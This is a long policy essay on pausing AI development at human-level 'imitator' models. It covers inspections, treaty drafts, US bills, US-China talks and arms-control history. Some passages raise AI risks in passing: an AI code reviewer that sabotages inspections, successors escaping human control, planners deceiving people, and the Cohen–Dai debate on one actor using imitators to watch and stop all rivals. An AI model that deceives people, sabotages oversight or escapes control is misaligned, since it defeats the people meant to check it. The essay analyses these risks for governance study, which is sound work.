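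| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, screening of what people ask models to do | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, securing known methods | Nobody can take back what has already leaked |

*Whistleblowing* is among the most promising ways to find secret projects. Scher suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum for informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar program for financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing becomes less reliable as AI takes over the research, because a secret project then needs fewer people who could expose it.

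A tip is more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the other state can't refuse. Scher recommends a similar right for AI, but notes that no country has ever used the convention's. Governments may hesitate to accuse each other even when a treaty allows it.

*Resident auditors* would work full-time inside companies that are likely to do forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could attend meetings, talk to staff and notice when a team's work doesn't match its stated plans. But a new training method may be only a few lines of code, so an auditor would need to be a good AI researcher to recognize one, and such people are scarce. Dario Amodei's plan to place outside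 evaluators inside AI companies could provide some early experience.

*AI review of code* could cover much more material than human auditors can read. An AI system would go through a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors never saw the company's other secrets. Inspectors would have to ensure that the company submitted all of its code and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer with misleading comments or disguised methods. They would also need to trust that the reviewer was competent and wasn't sabotaging the inspections.

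Scher thinks such reviews would be especially valuable for training runs at monitored data centers. Someone might discover a better method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors allowed only known methods there, an unfamiliar one would be evidence of forbidden research. The violator could still use it on the hidden chips, but would lose access to the largest clusters.

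One non-proliferation measure Scher describes would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This could be a compromise for imitators, because people could use imitators of doctors, lawyers or teachers without also getting thousands of imitation AI researchers. But the rule would give up some of the most valuable uses of imitators, including help with safety research. It would also be hard to enforce, because evaluators can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

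### How much research a ban could stop

Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less than the computing power of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and they are half as large as the draft treaty's limit. A cluster of 16 H100s could do about 200 projects of 10²¹ FLOP each in a year, so chip controls can't prevent this kind of research.

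The other half needed more computing, and even ideas developed with little computing often need larger tests. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many methods that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. A hidden project could therefore produce many ideas without knowing which would help train a successor. It would need more chips to find out, which would make it easier to detect.

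A ban could also work by discouraging people from doing the research. Companies would stop investing, journals would stop publishing and most researchers would obey the law. Scher expects that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

Even a cut to 10%, the top of that range, could make a large difference. If progress is proportional to effort, ln(*g*) falls to a tenth of its value, so *g* falls from 3 to about 1.1. The hidden cluster's wait for a capability that requires 10²⁷ FLOP then rises from 7.8 years to 78. This probably overstates the effect, since researchers often duplicate each other's work and the easiest ideas may not need many people. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of effort, *g* falls only to about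 1.4, and the wait is 25 years, or less than five for a capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP.

A worldwide average could also hide a concentrated effort, since a ban might stop nearly all academics and companies while one government kept a thousand of the best researchers working in secret. Imitators that can do AI research could replace many of the people who quit, so a cut in human effort might hardly slow the work. The ban seems most useful against open, widely shared research, which is also the research a small hidden project could most easily copy.

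### Is the price too high?

The draft treaty concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Scientists often can't predict where their work will lead. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for example, tested it mainly on translation. A review board asked to forbid only research on dangerous general AI might well have approved the work.

The authors reply that the ban would be narrow, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars, and that governments already restrict some dangerous research. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. But few people outside weapons programs need that information, whereas improvements in machine learning are useful in many fields. The authors admit that their restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A board that wanted to prevent another advance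 like the transformer would have to reject a lot of harmless work as well.

Surveillance is a more serious danger. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal devices, sting operations and lie detectors, which haven't been shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He estimates that the rules would affect thousands of people if they covered only technical staff at the leading companies, and tens of millions if they covered every software engineer.

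The draft treaty answers that unrestricted development is the greater threat to freedom, because an AI far beyond human ability could give one to ten people unrivaled power. That is a reason to accept some surveillance if it prevents such a system. It doesn't justify measures that add little, and the measures on Scher's list vary widely in how intrusive they are. Rewards for whistleblowers threaten almost nobody's privacy. Governments could start with those and with automated reviews at a few companies, and leave out lie detectors. The automated reviews would still need outside oversight, because whoever controls them decides what counts as suspicious.

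The ban could also hold back safety research, which a pause is supposed to allow time for. Many safety researchers develop new ways to train models, but inspectors would treat any unapproved method as a sign of forbidden work. A researcher with a promising way to make reinforcement learning safer might have to wait months for permission to test it.

Scher's paper offers a partial solution, a category of *controlled research* allowed under supervision. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and automated screening could make approval much faster than it is for medical trials. This would probably work well for studies of existing models, because they don't require new training methods. Plans to develop new training methods would need expert review, and governments that don't trust each other would have to agree on whose judgment to accept.

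## Agreements and laws between and within states

Inspectors can report that a developer has trained too large a model or used a forbidden method, but only a government can make the developer stop. Governments that want a pause have to agree to one and give some body the power to set the limits. They also have to decide how to punish anyone who breaks those limits and when the pause should end.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes draft treaty text on these political questions. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that any developer who exceeds its limits without authorization intends to build such a system, so nobody would have to prove intent. A pause at human-level imitators could use many of the same mechanisms.

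### Two countries in charge

Under the draft, the US and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The plan therefore needs both countries to join and then bring in the rest of the world.

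A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. The council would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them early. The council could act only if both its members agreed, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Because both governments would have to approve lasting changes, the limits would be hard to loosen but also hard to tighten. A fixed limit on training compute weakens as training methods improve, so a government that wanted the restraint to fade could refuse every update. As a partial remedy, the draft would let the Director-General immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

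The council would also approve *challenge inspections*, which are visits to sites where someone suspects a violation. If approval requires consensus, as the council's other decisions do, either superpower could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still use its satellites and spies, which the draft explicitly supports.

Other countries might resent an agreement run by two governments, and some, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, could seriously damage it because the supply of advanced chips depends on their companies. The draft lets the council invite other countries to its debates and anticipates that those with this kind of leverage might eventually become members.

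### Penalties for outsiders and for members

Only countries that joined the agreement could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues expect this restriction and pressure from the two superpowers to persuade nearly every country to join. Those that refused would face export controls first, then diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If one of them still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt the project. Every member would promise to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not to obstruct them. Members would try to settle disagreements through a dispute process to avoid unnecessary force.

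The justification for such strong measures is a comparison between a single superintelligence built outside the agreement and a large-scale nuclear war. That argument is weaker for a pause at human-level imitators. A successor slightly more capable than its human examples would break the rules without being able to destroy humanity, and few governments would risk a war with a nuclear-armed country like Russia to stop it. Penalties for a small violation would have to be milder, but they might not deter a country that expected a large advantage.

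The penalties are weakest against the US and China themselves. If one of them cheated, it could veto any action by the council, and sanctions would hurt both economies. The main penalty would be that the other country would start building again. That can work if inspectors discover the cheating early, as with a conditional pause between companies. But Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could have to choose between two dangers, letting a secret project continue or ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

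A member could also expel the inspectors and start training openly, and other countries might have only weeks to respond. The authors considered a stricter plan to scrap existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. Scrapping chips would be even less practical under a pause that allowed human-level imitators, because people would need a great many chips to run them.

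### How the pause would end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and development would take place in a single, globally monitored project. Leaders might also ask for progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

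The authors think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the danger but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt and shorten it later. A long halt depends heavily on the research restrictions, because the chip limits would not last without them.

It would be hard to tell when these conditions had been met, since lessons from imitators may not carry over to stronger systems. Governments could get better evidence by allowing one slightly stronger system at a time under close supervision, but that would mean gradually ending the pause before anyone was sure it was safe.

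The two governments might also read the same evidence differently. A country that expected to win the race after the pause would have reason to call the evidence sufficient, while one that expected to lose would have reason to ask for more. Because lifting the limits requires consensus, they would stay in place until the more reluctant government agreed, unless the other lost patience and withdrew. A more durable agreement would probably settle in advance how the two countries would share control of the eventual successor, or at least its benefits. Judging by Roussel and colleagues' model, this would also make states more willing to pause, because losing the race would harm them less.

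### Political will and the danger of misuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government currently has the political will for their treaty. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither the US nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They also list the agreement's drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the US would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer.

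They propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. Arms control has often worked this way. They note that the US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991.

But there are also good reasons not to wait: chips spread, governments may build secret data centers, and nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A nine-year negotiation that began in 2026 would finish in 2035, halfway through the decade in which *AI 2040* proposes to delay superintelligence. Staging therefore makes more sense if the early steps slow development themselves, or if governments write the later steps in advance and agree on what would trigger them.

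The authors accept that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of the agreement, such as centralized data centers and the tracking of researchers. They reply that superintelligence would threaten freedom more than the agreement would, and that governments already use many of these powers. The US, for example, conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. They suggest limiting the danger by sharing control between countries, defining the new powers narrowly and making their use transparent.

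Shared control of the inspections would help prevent one country from using them against another. It would protect citizens less, since two governments could each tolerate what the other did at home. Pausing AI development at human-level imitators would add another danger, because a government could use thousands of them to read messages and watch its critics. Independent courts and legislatures would have to prevent that, and many countries don't have them.

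### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when governments agree to a ban but not to inspections. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but created no inspectorate. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

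The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in the early 1970s. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the US had no right to inspect the site.

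In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. The convention's members later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the US rejected the result, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

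This history is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers to find secret AI projects. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior insider exposed it to the West for well over a decade. Soviet scientists couldn't easily travel or change jobs, so AI researchers might be more likely to talk. But a state could isolate a small team and have imitators do much of the work.

AI is easier to inspect than biological weapons in one important way. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, whereas a biological weapons program can grow bacteria in the same equipment as a vaccine factory and turn a small sample into a large stock.

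In other respects AI is the harder case. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Governments expect much more from AI, and companies already earn a great deal from it. The Soviet violation also did limited harm outside the country, because nobody used the weapons in a war. If a successor can escape human control, finishing it may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and discovering the violation 17 years later would be too late to prevent it.

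### Inspecting nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, includes inspections. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it. They try to detect whether enough has gone missing to make a bomb, which the agency counts as eight kilograms for plutonium.

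In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Inspections are only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on American protection or never wanted a bomb, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 parties.

The treaty has also failed in ways that a pause on AI would need to avoid. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. Iraq joined but ran a secret program to enrich uranium while inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. The inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each country can decide whether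 to accept it.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. Other countries then tried negotiations, aid and sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years to act after inspectors detected the problem, but they never found a penalty that was strong enough and that they were willing to use.

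Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement has to be stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it must prevent anyone from building a superintelligence even once. By that standard, a treaty that failed to stop four more countries from getting nuclear weapons would be a failure. The nuclear treaty also lets members leave with three months' notice, which under an AI agreement would give a departing country enough time to complete several large training runs.

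The nuclear treaty also puts most of the burden on the countries that are behind. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and requires inspections only of the others. For AI, the US and China are the countries that most need inspecting. A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They eliminated almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty ended in 2019, after the US accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. It shows that powerful rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but the inspectors were counting missiles, which are large and can't be copied or sent over the internet as AI models can.

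Nuclear power offers a useful comparison with imitators. Power plants usually run on uranium enriched to around 4%, while weapons use about 90%. Reaching 4% takes more than half of the work of reaching weapons grade, so a country with a large stock of reactor fuel has a head start on a bomb. Similarly, a developer with a good imitator has the starting point for a successor. Nuclear inspectors can handle this by measuring how enriched a sample is, but no equally good test exists for how far RL has moved a model away from human behavior.

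### What Congress could stop

A treaty would bind governments, which would then need domestic laws to bind their companies. The US has no such law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

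Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The first version covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and mainly aimed to give the government better information, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If applied to each model separately, that threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

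According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version did allow an official to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A successor that didn't seem likely to cause such an incident would remain legal, however far it exceeded human ability. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to it.

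Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. This could keep a successor off the market, but the company would already have built it. Someone could steal it, and if the company could use it internally without a license, it could use it to help develop still stronger systems.

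The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a pause. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A regulator could perhaps also use this power to cap the amount of RL in a training run, or to allow almost no growth in capability.

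Two narrower bills deal with emergencies and monitoring. The "kill switch" bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI company employees. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

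| Bill | Main power | Could it stop a successor? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block a model that seems dangerous | Perhaps, but only one model at a time |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse a license for release | It could stop the release, but probably not the training |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Limit growth in capabilities or the inputs to development | Yes, if the regulator set strict enough limits |
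| "Kill switch" bill | Shut down a model in an emergency | Only once there was an emergency |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Track automated AI research | No |

None of these bills would ban successors as a class. Even under the SAFE AI Act, a regulator would have to decide to use its power, and a later regulator could reverse the decision. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would gain about 21 points in those 18 months, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

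The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto anything they pass. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). His administration intervenes more than that statement suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize how the administration already handles new models. A White House group called the SI Force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

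A US law alone would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the regulator its powers now and making the strictest limits depend on similar limits in China. American negotiators would then have something concrete to offer, and Chinese officials could see that the US was able to keep its side of a bargain.

### Talks and declarations

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risks but haven't agreed to limit development. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis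 communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

By November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the US-China AI dialogue had started (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither government has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement extends one from 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

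Trump and Xi sounded further apart on global AI regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their positions at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. But Xi also called AI an engine of growth and urged countries to adopt it more widely, so his support for safety cooperation doesn't mean he would accept a halt.

These steps fit the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular meetings give officials a place to discuss limits if their leaders ever want them. But the nuclear hotline suggests that such contacts can be slow to produce stronger agreements. The US and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963, agreed on the first limits to their long-range missiles in 1972, and accepted extensive inspections on each other's territory only in 1987. They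 moved faster when their leaders were frightened or badly wanted a deal, but 24 years is far too long if successors are a few years away.

Smaller groups of countries have made broader promises. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. It might make companies' practices more transparent, but it gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

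In a speech on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN could give smaller countries more of a say than Scher and colleagues' two-member council would. But it can't force the US or China to stop, because both have a veto in the Security Council.

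### The odds of a ban everywhere

Michael Cohen, who had proposed using human imitators in 2019, later estimated how likely governments are to ban the dangerous alternative, very advanced agents that plan over the long term. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen (2022) gives a 30% chance that every wealthy, livable jurisdiction bans such agents, and a 20% chance that governments also successfully enforce the bans. He calls these figures deliberately optimistic and warns readers not to assume that his real estimates are close to them.

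Cohen's estimates for individual places are much higher: 90% for the European Union, 75% for China and 60% for the US, the UK, India, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. He gives 50% for Saudi Arabia, Israel, Iran and Russia, although for Iran and Russia he also counts the possibility that nobody able to build advanced AI wants to live there. He also gives a 50% chance that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber either retires before he can build such a system or finds nowhere he wants to live that allows it. Cohen includes Schmidhuber because one capable person and one willing host country could be enough to defeat the ban.

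If these 13 conditions were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be only about 0.1%, the product of the individual figures. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 50%, the lowest figure on the list. Cohen's estimate of 30% is therefore based on the assumption that most countries would act together. This is a strong argument for putting the US and China at the center, because an agreement between them could make every other ban more likely. If each country waited for a ban to spread on its own, there would be almost no chance of success.

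Cohen's figures also imply that governments would have a two-in-three chance of enforcing a worldwide ban. That seems high given the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, though chips are easier to trace than bacteria. Events since 2022 have affected the chances of adopting a ban more than the chances of enforcing one. Congress now has a draft law that could restrain stronger AI, and the US and China have a place to discuss it, but Trump's statement in Shenzhen makes an agreement during his presidency less likely.

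More recent writers, including Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, also think that efforts to win a global pause may well fail. American voters may support an AI slowdown more than their government does. Hashim and colleagues report that in a poll for their publication, Transformer, voters wanted the next president to back one. That president will take office in January 2029, which is more than two years away, over three times the average US lead over China in AI.

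## One cautious actor holding back everyone else

If governments can't agree on a ban in time, a company or country that is far enough ahead could try to stop everyone else on its own. Human-level imitators make this more tempting because their owner could put thousands of them to work without first learning to control anything stronger. Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) raised this possibility, and Wei Dai tested it at length in the discussion that followed.

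### A head start in computing

Cohen compared a cautious team that trains an imitator with a reckless team that trains a long-term planner by RL. He argued that to take over the world, the planner would have to predict how people would respond to its plans, so it would have to learn roughly as much about human behavior as the imitator does. If that takes *h* training steps, the imitator is then finished, but the planner needs *d* more steps to become dangerous, or *h* + *d* in total.

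Let *f* be the cautious team's computing power divided by the reckless team's. If the cautious team finishes its imitator in *T* months, the reckless team finishes its planner after

*T* × *f*(*h* + *d*)/*h* months.

Suppose *h* is 100, *d* is 10, *f* is 3 and the cautious team takes 12 months. The reckless team then takes about 40 months, so the cautious team has about 28 months to act.

Cohen first thought his argument needed *d* to be much smaller than *h*. He soon corrected himself, because any positive *d* helps the cautious team, which never has to do the extra steps. But *d* matters much less than *f* here, since the window would still be 24 months if *d* were zero.

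Dai doubted that the two systems needed similar amounts of training. An imitator has to reproduce people in detail, including habits and mistakes irrelevant to the task, while a planner can work out which details matter for its goal and ignore the rest. He pointed out that RL programs had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had.

Cohen replied that those programs had an unusually easy problem, since they could assume the other players would behave much as they did. He also thought planning was the larger job overall, because a planner must model the whole world under many possible plans, while an imitator only has to model a few people.

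Dai then granted that both systems might need to model human strategy, but argued that a safe imitator must also model human values accurately, while a dangerous planner only needs to predict that people would probably oppose it. Cohen thought moderate errors about values would be tolerable, for much the same reason he and Hutter later gave for calling imitators safe.

They didn't settle this in 2019. Language models have since given Cohen some support, because developers now train an imitator first and build the planner out of it. But this also means that a reckless team that steals or downloads a finished imitator can skip the first *h* steps and do only the last *d*, which his formula leaves out.

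Dai's other objection to the arithmetic concerned Cohen's suggestion that a few imitators could earn enough to pay for more computing, which would run more imitators, and so on. Dai answered that the reckless team could do the same and might start earlier, because many profitable jobs don't require a detailed model of people. Cohen conceded the point.

The table changes one assumption at a time from the example above.

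| Assumption | Cautious team finishes | Reckless team finishes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 12 months | 40 months | 28 months |
| The teams have equal computing | 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| The planner needs only half as much training as the imitator | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| The planner needs only a quarter as much | 12 months | 9 months | None |
| Both teams double their computing every year | 9 months | 21 months | 12 months |
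| The reckless team gets the imitator's weights as soon as it is finished | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |

So the plan needs a large advantage in computing and very good security. The computing advantage is plausible between countries, since the largest American data center has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. It is much less plausible between American companies, and the most reckless competitor could be one of them.

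### How many imitators it would take

Cohen first estimated that the cautious team could run only about *f* copies of its imitator by the time the reckless team finished, or three in the example. This estimate assumed an imitator that keeps learning while it works and calls in real people whenever it expects to learn a lot from their next action. He noted that a team that finished training before running copies could run many more, because training takes far more computing than running a copy.

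He was right about this, and the gap is very large. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), and running a model takes about 2. If the team moves all its training chips to running copies, the number of copies is therefore about

3 × (tokens in training) ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy).

If a model was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens over 12 months, and a copy working at human speed reads and writes 10 tokens a second, the team could run about 16,000 copies on the same chips. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 67,000 people working 40 hours a week. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, which might reduce this to a quarter, but it would still be a large organization.

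Dai asked how many copies would be enough to stop everyone else. Cohen was sure that 7 billion would be. He chose that number because he thought monitoring would be the most demanding part of the job, and it allowed roughly one copy for each person alive. This left some leeway, since one person could probably watch ten. He found it plausible that further discussion would convince him that 1,000 were enough, but he wasn't ready to defend a number that low.

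The world's chips could not quite run 7 billion imitators today. If the imitator has 100 billion parameters and each of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips performs like an H100, a chip at 40% of full speed could process about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 200 copies. All the chips together could then run 4 billion copies, or 1 billion at a quarter of that efficiency. The largest single data center, Colossus 2, could run between 60 million and 230 million.

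These copies would only read text. Watching video might take 300 tokens a second, and at that rate copies running on all the world's frontier chips could watch about 135 million people.

But a cautious actor wouldn't need to watch everyone. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a larger number of part-time informers. At one imitator for every 180 people, 39 million imitators could cover Cohen's 7 billion people. If only tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, the 16,000 copies in the example could watch all of them closely.

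Computing power therefore probably wouldn't stop the plan, but lack of access might. An imitator can only watch what someone lets it see, and a company in California has no right to read the files of a laboratory in Shanghai or of a military research office in its own country. It would need the consent of the governments involved or some way to overcome their resistance. Even access might not be enough, since the Stasi had nearly complete access to the people it watched and the state it served still collapsed within months.

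### Whether human-level help is enough

Dai asked what strategies could overcome other people's defenses using only human-level abilities. He compared two systems trying to deceive a particular person. A planner could build a model of the target and test different approaches on it, while an imitator could only do what its human trainer would have done, with the trainer's imperfect understanding. Cohen agreed that the planner would be much better at this, but thought it didn't matter as long as human-level work was enough for the job.

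Dai also suggested a way to narrow the gap. His post *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, from the same year, points out that imitators can be faster and cheaper than people but not smarter, and proposes combining them with predictors. The imitators could ask a predictor what would happen if they took some action, and use the answers to make better choices.

The predictor would need safe training too. Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) discusses one method. In randomly chosen rounds, nobody sees the predictor's answer. People answer the question themselves, and an automated system scores the predictor on how close its answer is to theirs. Since its answer can't influence theirs, the predictor can't raise its score by manipulating them.

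Cohen was willing to let his imitators consult a predictor, but that is awkward for a pause at human level. If the predictor's advice is good enough to beat a rival's defenses, the imitator and predictor together probably count as a successor under any rule based on capability, so the cautious actor would be using what it forbids everyone else to build.

Cohen's intuition was that a few dozen people could work out the remaining details within a year. Dai was "pretty skeptical", but he said the same of every approach to AI safety at the time and thought this one might deserve a place among several. The exchange did not produce a detailed plan.

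### The odds that someone tries

In a 2022 essay, Cohen gives a 35% chance that some group uses AI to watch or attack everyone who might build dangerous AI, including people in places whose governments haven't agreed to it. If all the relevant governments agreed, he would count it as law enforcement instead.

| Means | Attempted | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons and spyware, human-level AI, or other AI too weak to take over the world | 20% | 15% |
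| AI strong enough to take over the world, but built to avoid doing so | 15% | 13% |
| Either | 35% | 28% |

Cohen made these figures deliberately optimistic, as he did those for a worldwide ban. Even so, the three-in-four chance of success they imply for an attempt with human-level AI or weaker tools seems far too high. The group would have to stop every capable developer, including governments with nuclear weapons, and a single failure could be enough for a catastrophe.

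Cohen focused more on why one actor is unlikely to try to hold back everyone else. No existing organization seems to have the ambition to monitor and threaten every well-funded programmer in the world, including those who work for the US Department of Defense. A company's board and compliance team would object, and so would a Senate committee. New organizations might appear after human-level AI, but he saw no clear reason why their attitudes would be so different.

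His outlook is even worse if people aren't stopped. If it is legal to build dangerous agents, he gives at least a 97% chance that ten or more groups will build them carelessly. Some of these groups would think any design was safe. Others would fear catastrophe but overlook the particular danger that worries him.

The US monopoly on the atomic bomb is one good test of what a country does with a temporary lead like this. The US tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those 49 months, only the US had the bomb, and many of its leaders were afraid of what would happen when other countries got it.

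In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and the US would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the US to disarm first, and the talks failed. A few people argued that the US should threaten war to prevent a Soviet bomb, but the US government never did.

The US also misjudged how long it had. American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one almost four years earlier, partly because their spies had stolen the American design. A leader in AI could easily make the same mistake about a rival that keeps its best models secret.

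The comparison is inexact because the US had only a few bombs at first and a war against the Soviet Union would have killed a great many people, whereas an AI developer might hope to stop its rivals without killing anyone. Still, the American government had more time, power and legitimacy than an AI company is likely to have, and it didn't use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

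### Spending a lead on caution

In most current versions of the idea, a leading company or alliance would build up its lead and then use the extra time to make its own systems safe, without necessarily stopping anyone else. Scott Alexander's Plan C applies this approach to companies, and Greenblatt's Plan B applies it to the US government.

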